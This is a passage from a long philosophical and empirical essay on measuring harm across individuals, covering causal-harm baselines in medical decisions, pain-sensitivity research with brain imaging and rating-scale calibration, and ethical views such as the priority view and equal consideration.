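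The gap between 16 and 20 per cent comes entirely from the 40 patients whom nothing would have saved. The choice of baseline matters more. If Richens and colleagues made Treatment 1 the default action, then by their formula Treatment 2 would harm 16 per cent of patients instead of 10, and leaving patients untreated would harm 30 per cent instead of none.

### Objections from each side

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. They think this would make treating nobody preferable to Treatment 2, which saves 300 more lives per 1,000 patients. They are right if the hospital only minimises harm. But under the rule with λ, treating nobody scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treating nobody scores higher only if λ is greater than 3. The objection still has some force, because Richens and colleagues use values of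 10 and 100 in their drug example and consider a fairly large λ appropriate in medicine.

Another objection, from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, is that the default action can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero. In an appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues reply that of course no action is worse than itself, and that anyone who wants to know whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug. This is a good reply, but it makes the amount of harm depend on which question we ask.

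They object in turn that Beckers and colleagues count Treatment 1 as harmful although it leaves no patient worse off than no treatment would. People usually measure a medicine's harms against a placebo, and they would say that a patient who needed a different medicine benefited less from the first one, not that it harmed her. The amount of harm also depends on which other treatments are available. If the hospital stopped offering Treatment 2, the harm from Treatment 1 would fall from 16 per cent to zero, although its effect on each patient would not change. Beckers and colleagues could reply that a doctor who keeps using an outdated treatment does harm her patients. That seems a reasonable criticism of the doctor, but it is less convincing as a reason to call the drug itself harmful.

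The richer test of causation can also give strange results. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier dead, but a second sniper would have done so if the officer had attempted a rescue. If we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harming the soldier. Although holding facts fixed gives the right answer about Batman's heart attack, this answer is arguably wrong, because the soldier would have died either way.

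### A personal baseline

Both definitions leave the baseline open, which matters more when a machine compares different people. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who can prescribe medication or perform surgery. The medication keeps the patient stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery restores her to full health, a utility of 1, but has a small probability *p* of killing her.

If the patient's default is full health, staying on medication harms her by 0.5, and surgery has the lower expected harm. If she has taken the medication for some time and is used to it, they think 0.5 is a reasonable default. Staying on it then does her no harm, while surgery has an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so the medication is better. (Strictly, their formula gives an expected harm of 0.5 × (1 − *p*) for the medication when the default is full health, because a patient whom surgery would have killed loses nothing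 by avoiding it. This doesn't change the ranking.)

That seems sensible as advice to one patient, who may not want to risk a life she finds good enough. But suppose the hospital has one slot for an operation that is safe for both Ana and Ben. Ana has been ill for ten years. Her utility is 0.4 without the operation and would be 0.9 with it. Ben fell ill last month, and his utility is 0.7 without the operation and would be 1 with it. The table shows how much missing the operation would harm each of them, according to the formula from *Quantifying Harm*.

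| Default utility | Harm to Ana | Harm to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| What each is used to (0.4 for Ana, 1 for Ben) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Full health for both (1) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A tolerable life for both (0.5) | 0.1 | 0 |

With personal defaults, Ben gets the operation, although Ana is worse off and would gain more from it. The example of the landlord's repair crew had a similar problem, because years of cold winters had lowered one tenant's rating. But Ana accurately reports that her life is worth 0.4, and the formula still leaves out her illness because it has lasted so long.

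A personal baseline also gives institutions a bad incentive. If the hospital leaves Ben waiting until he is used to 0.7, its measured harm falls to zero even though no one has treated him. Beckers and colleagues don't specify how long a state must last to become someone's default, so a hospital would have to choose a time, and a shorter one would make its record look better.

The best argument for personal baselines is that losing something can be worse than never having had it. Someone who loses her sight has to give up plans and skills that she built around seeing. That is a reason to include the disruption when we estimate her utility, but it doesn't justify counting a person who has always lived with a serious illness as unharmed when a hospital could cure her and doesn't.

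Personal baselines can also protect people from others who would gain at their expense. In another case from *Quantifying Harm*, doctors could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues use a default in which everyone's current state of health continues, so killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. This works only if the patients' default is to die, because if it were to stay alive, leaving Billy alone would count as harming all five. It seems better to say that killing Billy would wrong him, regardless of the total harm, than to rely on low defaults for dying patients.

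There is also some evidence that people use personal baselines. Francesco Rigoli and his colleagues found that people make different choices about identical sums of money in high-value and low-value settings. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people's defaults may shift with the setting. Even if they are right, that would only show how people judge outcomes, not that a hospital should treat Ana's years of illness as a reason to put her second.

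### A common baseline

A common baseline avoids these problems, because two patients with the same prospects get the same number however long they have been ill. But it requires a stronger assumption about comparing people. Personal defaults require only unit comparability, as does comparing any two losses. If we apply a default of 0.5 to both patients, we also need level comparability, because we have to know that 0.5 on Ana's scale is the same level of well-being as 0.5 on Ben's.

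The level of a common baseline also matters. If it is low, some real losses don't count as harm. With a default of 0.5, for example, Ben's fall from 1 to 0.7 is not a harm, much as the professor's lost IQ points were not a harm on the non-comparative account. If the baseline is full health, nearly everyone with a treatable illness counts as harmed. Beckers and colleagues also allow the default to be a range, so that an outcome below the range is a harm, one above it is a benefit, and one inside it is neither. This helps when the standard is vague, but someone still has to choose where the range begins.

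Using the same default action for everyone is different from using the same default utility. If the hospital compares each schedule with giving no treatment, postponing Ana's and Ben's appointments by two weeks harms neither of them, as long as late treatment is better than none. Compared with treatment today, the same delay could harm both. The hospital would apply one rule to everyone in either case, but it could avoid counting the delay as a harm by choosing the less demanding default of no treatment.

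A common baseline that isn't too low seems fairer than a personal one when a hospital is sharing out a scarce treatment. But to decide compensation for a mistake, the hospital needs to know how much the mistake harmed each patient, so it should compare her with how she would have been without it, a baseline that differs from person to person.

### The debate in precision medicine

Statisticians have disagreed about a related question in precision medicine, which tries to choose the best treatment for each patient using data about many patients. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that doctors should consider both how many patients a treatment would save and how many it would kill who would otherwise have lived. They take "first, do no harm" to mean that the patients it kills should count for more than those it saves. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating patients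 if this improves the average outcome.

*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of harm. A treatment causes counterfactual harm if this particular patient would have done better without it. It causes interventionist harm if patients with the same known characteristics do worse with it on average. A randomised trial can measure interventionist harm, because it shows how each group does. It usually can't measure counterfactual harm, because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without the treatment.

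This affects the numbers in the two-treatment example. A trial of either treatment would find that 20 per cent of treated patients and 50 per cent of untreated patients died. Those results are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of patients dying if treated but living if untreated. The figures of 0 and 10 per cent, and of 16 and 20 per cent, depend on the story about how the treatments work and on the assumption that the patients' characteristics are independent.

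Sarvet and Stensrud also question why harm should get extra weight. Withholding a treatment from someone it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to someone it would cure. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 2 saves 400 patients in 1,000 and kills 100 who would have lived. A doctor who gave each of those 100 deaths more than four times the weight of a life saved would refuse to use it, and 500 patients would die instead of 200. The view that a doctor is more responsible for deaths she causes than for those she fails to prevent is about how doctors should act, and the patients lose as much either way.

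The disagreement may be narrower in practice. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, a reply to Mueller and Pearl, that people will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings whichever notion of harm they use. When there are more than two treatments, though, the baseline can cause problems even if everyone agrees on the facts. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) use the current standard of care as the baseline in an imaginary tuberculosis example with six possible outcomes, ranked from death to a cure without side effects.

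| | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep a latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get a highly drug-resistant infection, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get a less drug-resistant infection, 1/6 recover without side effects |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two-thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A hospital that switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore end up using weak antibiotics, which harm most patients compared with no treatment.

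The circle arises because this method counts how many patients do worse, not how much worse. If we score the outcomes from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. Richens and colleagues' formula includes the size of each loss, but with these scores and any λ above 0, it still ranks whichever option is the default highest, because the other two have the same expected utility and some expected harm.

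### What would settle the choice

Neither group offers a general method for choosing a baseline. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* accepts that reasonable people can disagree about, for example, whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life, and treats this as a disagreement about the default. Richens and colleagues think that asking whether an action was harmful without specifying a comparison is like asking whether a treatment is effective without saying what it is more effective than.

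Facts can settle part of the question. Hospital records show what care patients normally receive, and a trial can show how patients do on average without a drug. But even the question of what would have happened otherwise can have more than one answer. Pitcovski imagines a town that has to execute one person by midnight, or an army will torture everyone in it for life. A lottery selects Joseph, who dies painfully of poison. If he hadn't died, perhaps the lottery would have selected somebody else, in which case his death was terrible for him. Or perhaps he would have survived the poison and the army would have tortured him and everyone else, in which case dying was better for him.

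The purpose of the comparison is a better guide to which baseline to use. We should compare a drug with no drug to find out whether it has side effects, and compare a doctor's actions with the accepted standard of care to find out whether she was negligent. When a hospital chooses between patients, it has to justify its baseline to the patient it doesn't choose, and it would be hard to justify to Ana that she comes second because she has been ill for longer.

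The hospital may not need to agree on an exact common baseline. With the numbers above, Ana gets the operation under any common baseline above 0.4, so people who disagree about whether to use full health or a merely tolerable life can still agree that she should have it.

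## Whether differences in sensitivity can be measured

After choosing a baseline, a hospital still has to work out why Ana rated the two-week delay 8 and Ben rated it 3. They may differ in susceptibility, felt sensitivity or how they use the scale. Doctors can measure susceptibility by what happens to people's bodies. Felt sensitivity and scale use are much harder to tell apart, because most of the evidence about both comes from the same ratings.

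### Different injuries from the same event

To measure susceptibility, we need to compare how the same event affects different people. Car crashes provide good evidence because a driver and the passenger in the next seat experience nearly the same impact. In a 2013 analysis for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Charles Kahane used such pairs to estimate that an adult's risk of dying from a given impact rises by about 3 per cent with each year of age. This compounds over forty years, so a 70-year-old is more than three times as likely to die from the same impact as a 30-year-old.

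Differences in how people use rating scales can't explain this difference, because it wasn't measured with ratings. The figure combines two kinds of susceptibility, since older people's bones break more easily and they are less likely to survive a given injury. It is also an average, so it doesn't show how a particular 70-year-old would fare, although a bone scan would help predict that.

Susceptibility depends on people's surroundings as well as their bodies. Kahane also found that women were about 17 per cent more likely than men of the same age to die from a similar impact. In 2022 the same agency estimated the gap at about 18 per cent in cars built before 2010 and about 6 per cent in newer ones, though the second estimate is imprecise. Seat belts and airbags had changed between the two groups of cars. How much a delay damages Ana's joints could similarly depend on whether she gets physiotherapy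 while she waits.

### The same heat and very different ratings

Measuring felt sensitivity requires a different design, in which everyone gets the same stimulus and nobody is injured. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation*, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) studied 101 healthy adolescents and adults. In a first session, participants rated heat between 35 and 49 °C. They then lay in a brain scanner, where a device heated their skin to 47 or 48 °C for about ten seconds at a time and they rated the pain from 0 to 10.

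The average pain rating for 48 °C was 3.9, but individual ratings ranged from 0.07, or almost no pain, to 10, the most the scale allowed. A statistical model classified 37 participants as having low pain sensitivity, 41 as moderate and 23 as high.

Hoeppli and colleagues think these ratings mostly reflect real differences in pain. The three groups did not differ in anxiety, depression, sleep or the tendency to catastrophise about pain, all of which might have biased their ratings. Starting from 43 °C, the highly sensitive participants also reported an increase in pain after a smaller rise in temperature than the least sensitive participants did. Neither argument is conclusive. People can habitually give high ratings without being anxious, and someone who rates every mild pain as 0 will also seem not to notice a small rise in temperature.

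Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, offered a way to check without relying on what people say. Within the same person, it easily detected the difference between 47 and 48 °C. But when Hoeppli and colleagues compared different people, they found no brain region where activity at 48 °C rose or fell with reported pain. They also tried the Neurologic Pain Signature, an established brain pattern for pain, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.002. A model they trained on their own data did little better.

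They got the same result with painful cold, which they tested on 73 people. But people who rated a loud, painless sound as louder did show more activity in the brain's hearing areas. So the method could detect differences between people's ratings for at least one sense, which made its failure with pain more puzzling.

### Larger studies of pain and the brain

That study may have been too small. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses six fMRI datasets with 1,046 people in China, the United States and South Korea. In the main analysis, 399 people each received ten identical laser pulses on the back of the hand. Their average pain ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10. People who reported more pain had stronger responses in many brain regions, and the strongest correlations were about 0.4.

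Zhang and colleagues estimate that a study would need about 280 people to have a good chance of detecting even half of these correlations across the brain. They also trained a model on half of the participants, and it explained about 24 per cent of the variation in the ratings of the rest. The model also worked for other kinds of pain and other groups of people, though sometimes much less well.

For comparing two people, 24 per cent isn't much. If we guessed that everybody would give the average rating, we would typically be wrong by about 1.7 points. With the model, this falls to about 1.5. If we picked two people at random and used the model to guess which had reported more pain, we would be right about two times in three (assuming ratings and predictions roughly follow a bell curve).

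*Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals* (Tiemann, Bott and colleagues, August 2026) is less encouraging. The researchers tested 161 people in Munich with laser pulses, then repeated the test about a month later. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. One brain wave, called P2, was larger in people who reported more pain, and the best models explained 14 to 17 per cent of the differences between people.

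The pattern replicated when the same people were tested again, but it explained almost none of the differences between people in a separate group of 111 in Beijing. The brain responses that tracked how one person's pain varied from pulse to pulse did so in both cities.

The Beijing participants were younger than those in Munich and received fewer than half as many pulses. The Beijing researchers had also adjusted the strength of the laser to each person, which may have reduced the differences that a model could predict. The top of the pain scale was the most pain a person could tolerate in Munich and the worst pain imaginable in Beijing. So the failure in Beijing doesn't show that EEG can't detect differences between people, but a brain measure isn't reliable if it stops working in another city.

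These studies suggest that brain responses vary with how much pain different people report, at least in fMRI, but only loosely. Brain responses track changes in one person's pain more closely.

### What a brain measurement would prove

A future scanner that predicted everyone's pain ratings perfectly would still have been trained on ratings. If Ana and Ben felt the same pain but gave different numbers out of habit, the scanner would predict those different numbers, and the hospital would be no closer to knowing whether one of them was in more pain.

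Even an imperfect correlation between brain responses and ratings can be informative. The brain responds to a laser pulse within a fraction of a second, before the person has chosen a number, so the correlation is hard to explain only by differences in how people use numbers. It suggests that at least some of the spread in ratings reflects differences in how people respond to the laser. Those differences may not be in pain, because painful stimuli also grab attention, and some people may react more strongly to anything sudden. Zhang and colleagues found weaker correlations for touch, sounds and flashes of light than for pain, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

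Brain responses are also not measured in units of pain. If Ana's response is 30 per cent stronger than Ben's, we can conclude that she is in more pain only by assuming that the same feeling produces the same brain response in everyone, which a determined sceptic rejects. To conclude that she is in 30 per cent more pain, we would also have to assume that pain increases in proportion to the response.

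Finding no correlation wouldn't prove much either. If two people's scans look alike and their ratings differ, they may use the scale differently, or the scanner may not detect whatever makes one of them hurt more. Hoeppli and colleagues warned against using fMRI to check people's reports of pain in legal disputes, and that warning holds even for a model that explains a quarter of the variation.

### Vignettes and calibration questions

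Another approach is to measure scale use directly and correct for it. In 2004 Gary King and his colleagues, including the Joshua Salomon who later led the work on disability weights, proposed doing this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. The method has three steps:

1. Ana and Ben each rate their own pain.
2. They read the same vignettes and rate the pain of the people described, using the same scale.
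3. We compare each patient's own rating with the ratings that he or she gave the vignettes.

Suppose Maria's knee aches on the stairs, and Tom's knee wakes him every night. Ana rates Maria's pain 6, Tom's 9 and her own 8. Ben rates Maria's 1, Tom's 4 and his own 3. Both place their own pain two-thirds of the way from Maria's to Tom's, so the gap between 8 and 3 disappears when each rating is measured relative to the other two.

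This works only if Ana and Ben understand the vignettes in the same way and rate other people as they rate themselves. The economist Angus Deaton and others doubt the first condition, because some readers may have more empathy than others or fill in missing details from their own lives. If Ana really does feel pain more intensely, she may also imagine Tom's knee hurting the way hers would. She will then rate Tom's pain high for the same reason she rates her own high, and the correction will remove a real difference in felt sensitivity.

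Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, avoid some of these problems with calibration questions, whose true answer should be the same for everyone. Some of theirs are vignettes, but others ask about things like the darkness of a grey circle. They found that, apart from random errors, each person's answers were close to a straight-line function of everybody else's:

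rating = shifter + stretcher × average person's rating

The shifter measures whether someone tends to give high or low numbers, and the stretcher measures how much of the scale they use. Here is an invented example with ratings from 0 to 100.

| | Average person | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light grey circle | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Medium grey circle | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Dark grey circle | 70 | 80 | 60 |
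| Harm from the delay | | 80 | 30 |
| Harm after correction | | 70 | 46 |

Ana's stretcher is 0.75, because her rating goes up by 15 whenever the average goes up by 20, and her shifter is 27.5. To correct her 80, we subtract 27.5 and divide by 0.75, which gives 70. Ben's shifter is −27.5 and his stretcher is 1.25, so the same correction changes his 30 to 46. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 24, so about half of it came from scale use.

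Benjamin and colleagues tested the method on 3,358 people from an online marketplace for paid tasks, using 18 calibration questions. People who gave high ratings on the calibration questions also tended to rate their own lives highly. Correcting for scale use and random error cut the apparent inequality in well-being, measured by its variance, by more than half. The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with people's demographic characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. As a check, the researchers asked people to rate quantities such as their own height on a 0-to-100 scale, and the corrected ratings matched the real measurements better than the uncorrected ones did.

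The method can't yet correct individual scores reliably enough for the hospital. Benjamin and colleagues found that, with a realistic number of calibration questions, corrected scores for individuals are noisy and biased, so they correct averages and other statistics for whole groups. Asking people to rate grey circles also captures only their general habits with numbers, which Benjamin and colleagues estimate account for about three-fifths of the differences in scale use. The rest depends on what people are rating, so someone might be cautious about calling pain severe but not about calling a circle dark.

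Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati praised the paper highly in The Unjournal's interim evaluation, *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), and its authors are still revising it. There is little other direct evidence on whether people's scales are comparable. Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys* reports a pilot with 128 people, too few for a clear answer.

### Can rescaling reverse a ranking?

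Even if Ana and Ben used the scale in exactly the same way, the steps between the numbers might not be equal. Happiness surveys give us only the order of people's answers, so any stretching or squeezing of the scale that preserves the order fits the answers equally well. But this changes the averages, and can reverse which of two groups is happier on average. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that almost any finding from such surveys could be reversed in this way.

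The hospital's three schedules show when this matters. Ana rated A, B and C at 8, 2 and 0, and Ben rated them at 3, 5 and 6. If both patients share the scale, A has the highest total harm however we rescale the numbers, because its higher rating (8) is above the higher ratings of B and C (5 and 6), and its lower rating (3) is above their lower ratings (2 and 0). The ranking of B and C is much less certain. C has a lower total than B only if the step from 5 to 6 is smaller than the step from 0 to 2. That could easily be false if patients treat 6 as the point where a harm becomes serious, and B would then have the lowest total.

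*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025, revised June 2026) investigates how unequal the steps are. It gives a scale a score of 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole range. In an online survey of 1,127 people in the United States and Britain, respondents moved sliders to show what distances they had assumed between the numbers on a life-satisfaction scale. Among the 883 who passed the researchers' checks, the average score was 0.17, and about 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24.

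Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. For about 60 per cent of them, some rescaling would reverse the direction of the result, so Bond and Lang were right that the problem is widespread. But only about 25 per cent would reverse if the steps on the scale were no more unequal than people's answers suggest, and almost none of the papers' statistically significant main findings would.

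That supports claims such as "unemployment makes people less satisfied". But Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the relative sizes of effects, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, are much less reliable. Rankings of total harm often depend on these relative sizes. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, a score of only about 0.06 would make schedules B and C tie if the unequal steps fell in the right places.

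All this concerns how the numbers are spaced. Kaiser and Lepinteur set aside whether one person's 6 means the same as another's, so their results don't show that Ana's 8 is comparable with Ben's 3.

### Ratings that predict what people do

People's satisfaction ratings predict their later behaviour, which would be surprising if the ratings were just made-up numbers. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used surveys from three countries that had followed the same people for years. The less satisfied people said they were with something such as their job, home or partner, the more likely they were to leave it later, and the relationship was close to a straight line.

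The straight line is evidence that the steps on these scales are fairly even, at least if the chance of leaving rises steadily with dissatisfaction. It also shows that many people's ratings contain real information about how they feel. But a trend across a large population can coexist with big differences in how people use the scale. If a third of people rated everything two points too low, the trend would be weaker but still there.

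The link with behaviour doesn't show whose feelings are stronger either. Like Jevons's worker, Ana would leave her job no sooner or later if everything in her life felt twice as intense.

### Knee pain and what X-rays miss

A 2021 knee study shows how researchers can mistake a difference in physical damage for a difference in felt sensitivity or in how people use pain scales. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same grade for osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints. Because the grades match, researchers could wrongly assume that the knees are equally damaged.

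Emma Pierson and her colleagues suspected that the grade was incomplete, so they trained a model to predict patients' own pain scores from the X-rays, rather than radiologists' grades. They used data from about 4,200 people and tested the model on patients whose X-rays were not in the training data. The model's predictions accounted for 43 per cent of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, compared with only 9 per cent for the standard grade. Much of the gap therefore seemed to come from damage inside the knee that the standard grade did not count.

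This is unusually good evidence that a difference isn't due to scale use, because an X-ray contains no information about how a patient uses a pain scale. However, later research found that models can often identify a patient's race from an X-ray, even when doctors can't see how. A model that did this could predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage, and would then seem to explain more of the gap than it did. A stricter test is whether the model also predicts differences in pain between patients of the same race.

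More than half of the gap remained unexplained, and some of it may have causes outside the knee. *Elucidating factors contributing to disparities in pain-related experiences among adults* measured temporal summation, the way pain builds up when the same pinprick is repeated, in people with knee osteoarthritis or at risk of it. After allowing for factors such as income and smoking, sociodemographic group accounted for 5.7 per cent of the variation at the knee and 9.6 per cent at the hand, where knee damage can't easily explain a difference. Researchers usually measure temporal summation by how much a person's ratings rise between the first prick and the last, which cancels out a habit of giving high numbers but not a habit of using more of the scale.

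Asking somebody else to judge the pain isn't a good solution to these problems. In 2018 Seers and colleagues reviewed 80 studies that compared patients' pain ratings with those of the professionals treating them, and in most the professionals gave lower ratings. The errors can also differ between groups of patients. In a 2016 paper, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 222 white medical students and junior doctors in the United States. About half endorsed at least one false belief about biological differences between Black and white people, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who held more of these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain as lower than a white patient's and recommended less suitable treatment.

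If a hospital replaced Ana's rating with a nurse's, it would have to worry about how the nurse uses the scale and what she believes about patients like Ana, instead of how Ana uses the scale.

### Telling felt sensitivity from scale use

For now, the hospital can measure how much a delay would damage each patient's joints and track each patient's pain over time. Comparing Ana's ratings this month with her ratings last month is more reliable than comparing them with Ben's, though the way she uses the scale may also change. Benjamin and colleagues found that nearly 90 per cent of the variation in people's stretchers persisted over about seven weeks, but only about half of the variation in their shifters did.

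When two patients have equal damage but give different ratings, the hospital can't yet tell how much of the gap is a difference in pain. An experiment could help by separately changing how strongly people feel pain and how they use the rating scale. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, makes skin more sensitive to heat. Researchers could give a capsaicin cream to a random half of the participants and an inactive cream to the rest. Within each group, they could tell a random half that 10 means the worst pain they have ever had, and the others that it means the worst pain anyone could endure. Everyone would then rate the same heat.

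The cream would change how much the heat hurt, while the instructions should mostly change the ratings people gave. A good correction method would remove the gap caused by the instructions and keep the gap caused by the cream. Correcting with grey circles might leave the instructions gap in place, because people can change how they use a pain scale without changing how they rate circles. Correcting with vignettes about pain might remove some of the cream gap, if people with sore skin imagine other people's pain as worse.

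With several hundred participants, researchers could test brain measurements the same way. A useful measurement would change with the cream but not with the instructions. If a method passed, the hospital would have a reason to trust its corrections for ordinary patients like Ana and Ben. The method still couldn't detect a difference that made all of one person's feelings stronger without changing anything she said or did.

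## Whether greater sensitivity should count for more

Suppose researchers solved all these problems, and the hospital knew for certain that a two-week delay would do the same damage to Ana's and Ben's joints but reduce Ana's well-being twice as much as Ben's. An injury scale would still give them equal scores. Should the hospital double Ana's score?

If harm is a loss of well-being, Ana's harm is twice as large as Ben's. Doubling her score wouldn't be special treatment, because each unit of her harm would get the same weight as a unit of his. Equal scores would give each unit of her suffering half the weight of his. Anyone who opposes the doubling therefore has to argue either that Ana's extra suffering isn't part of the harm, or that a larger harm doesn't always give someone a stronger claim.

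### Equal suffering counts equally

The philosopher Peter Singer holds that we should give the same weight to similar interests, no matter whose they are. This principle, which he calls the equal consideration of interests, often requires unequal treatment. In *Practical Ethics* (1979) he imagines finding two people after an earthquake, with only two doses of morphine. One is in agony from a crushed leg, and the other is in slight pain from a gashed thigh. Singer would give both doses to the person with the crushed leg, because even her second dose would relieve more pain than the other person's first.

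Suppose both people have the same gash, but one is in agony only because her nerves are more sensitive. The reason for giving her both doses still applies, and it would be strange to tell her that her agony matters less because her wound is small.

This is a strong argument when a doctor is relieving pain, but the principle has less welcome implications. If perfect measurement showed that Robbins's Brahmin really was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable, equal consideration would favour giving him anything he would enjoy ten times as much.

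### People who gain a great deal and people who gain little

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case, the utility monster, which gains far more well-being from whatever it consumes than other people lose by giving it up. If we want the largest possible total well-being, everybody should sacrifice everything to the monster, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts.

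Parfit replied that we can't really imagine such a being. Its life would have to be millions of times better than any we know, so our reaction to the example may not be reliable. That is fair for the extreme case, but the Brahmin's tenfold difference is easier to imagine and still troubling.

The objection is also weaker for pain than for pleasure. If someone suffers a thousand times as much as other people from an ordinary headache, giving her the last painkiller seems right, and even giving her the whole packet seems much less outrageous than feeding the monster. Feeding the monster is wrong partly because badly off people have to give up what little they have to a being that is already far better off.

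Amartya Sen raised a related problem about people who gain unusually little from income. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), he imagined a disabled man who gets half as much well-being from any given income as his neighbour. Suppose, for illustration, that an income of *x* pounds gives the neighbour √*x* units of well-being and the disabled man ½√*x*. There are three natural ways to divide £100 between them.

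| Aim | Disabled man | Neighbour | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | £20 | £80 | 11.2 |
| Equal incomes | £50 | £50 | 10.6 |
| Equal well-being | £80 | £20 | 8.9 |

The disabled man is already worse off when incomes are equal, and maximising total wellbeing takes £30 from him. Sen proposed instead that if one person would be worse off than another at every level of income, that person should get more income than the other.

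The same thing happens with losses. If both men have £50 and one of them must lose £10, the loss would harm the disabled man by 0.37 units or his neighbour by 0.75. A program that minimised total harm would take the money from the disabled man because he is less sensitive to losing it, even though that low sensitivity is part of his disadvantage.

Disabled people often gain more from extra money, because it pays for things like a wheelchair. But Sen's argument requires only that some people gain little from it, such as someone whose depression dulls every pleasure. The program correctly calculates that the neighbour loses more well-being, yet the example shows that knowing whose loss is larger isn't enough to decide who should bear it.

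### The priority view

The priority view, which Parfit named, is a popular response to both examples. It holds that a gain or loss matters more the worse off the person is. Formally, the value of an outcome is

*g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + …

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the well-being of each person, and *g* is a function that rises with well-being, but more and more slowly. If someone's well-being is *w* and she suffers a harm of size *h*, the moral cost is

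*g*(*w*) − *g*(*w* − *h*).

The square root is a simple example of such a function. The table uses it to compare Ana and Ben when the delay harms her by 20 units and him by 10.

| Well-being before the delay | Moral cost of Ana's loss | Moral cost of Ben's loss | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for both | 1.59 | 0.75 | Ana |
| 30 for Ana, 50 for Ben | 2.31 | 0.75 | Ana |
| 90 for Ana, 20 for Ben | 1.12 | 1.31 | Ben |

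If both start at 50, Ana's loss counts for slightly more than twice as much as Ben's, because it also leaves her worse off than him. If she starts at 90, Ben's loss counts for more than hers only if he starts below about 25.

Sensitivity therefore affects the priority view's answer through both the size of a loss and how well off someone is to begin with. A person who suffers more than others from most setbacks will tend to be worse off, so the view will usually favour her. It will give less weight to gains for someone who is unusually sensitive only to pleasures, because she will tend to be better off. The view can still justify sacrifices to the monster. If the monster's well-being is 10,000, a gain of about 150 units is enough to justify taking 10 from someone at 50.

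The priority view also conflicts with Singer's principle of equal consideration. If two patients have equally bad migraines and one has a better life in other ways, Singer's principle favours neither, while the priority view gives the last painkiller to the patient with the worse life. Critics find this odd, because the pain is just as bad for both. A defender can agree that the pain is equally bad and still say that the worse-off patient has a stronger claim to relief.

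How much extra weight the worse off should get is a moral question, so nobody can discover the right function *g* by measuring people. If Ana starts at 90, Ben comes first when he starts below 25 if *g* is a square root, but below 45 if *g* is a logarithm.

### Sensitivity that people choose

Another objection to favouring sensitive people is that some are responsible for their sensitivity. John Rawls compared a man content with milk, bread and beans to one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He thought fairness doesn't require giving the second man more, because people can take responsibility for their aims and adjust them to what they can reasonably expect. As in Scanlon's example of the man and his monument, the strength of the man's preference doesn't by itself give him a strong claim on others.

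Philosophers disagree about which tastes people should be held responsible for. G. A. Cohen thought it depends on whether the person could have avoided the taste or could now get rid of it, while Ronald Dworkin thought it depends on whether she identifies with it. On Dworkin's view, a music lover who is glad to care so much about music can't call her expensive taste bad luck, but someone with a craving she wishes she didn't have can reasonably treat it as a handicap.

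On either view, Ana shouldn't be held responsible for sensitive nerves that she neither chose nor wants. The amateur pianist who loses a finger is a harder case, because she chose to build her life around the piano and is glad she did. But the principle is most plausible as a limit on what she can ask others to provide. The public may not owe her a grand piano, but a careless driver who crushes her hand can hardly discount her loss because she chose to care so much about playing.

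A view like this also has to distinguish between harms that score the same on any scale. Two patients could suffer equally from a week of hospital food, one because of nausea and the other because he has trained himself to enjoy only fine cooking. Even if people could measure the patients' distress exactly, they would still disagree about whether the hospital owes them equal help.

### Thin skulls and delicate paper

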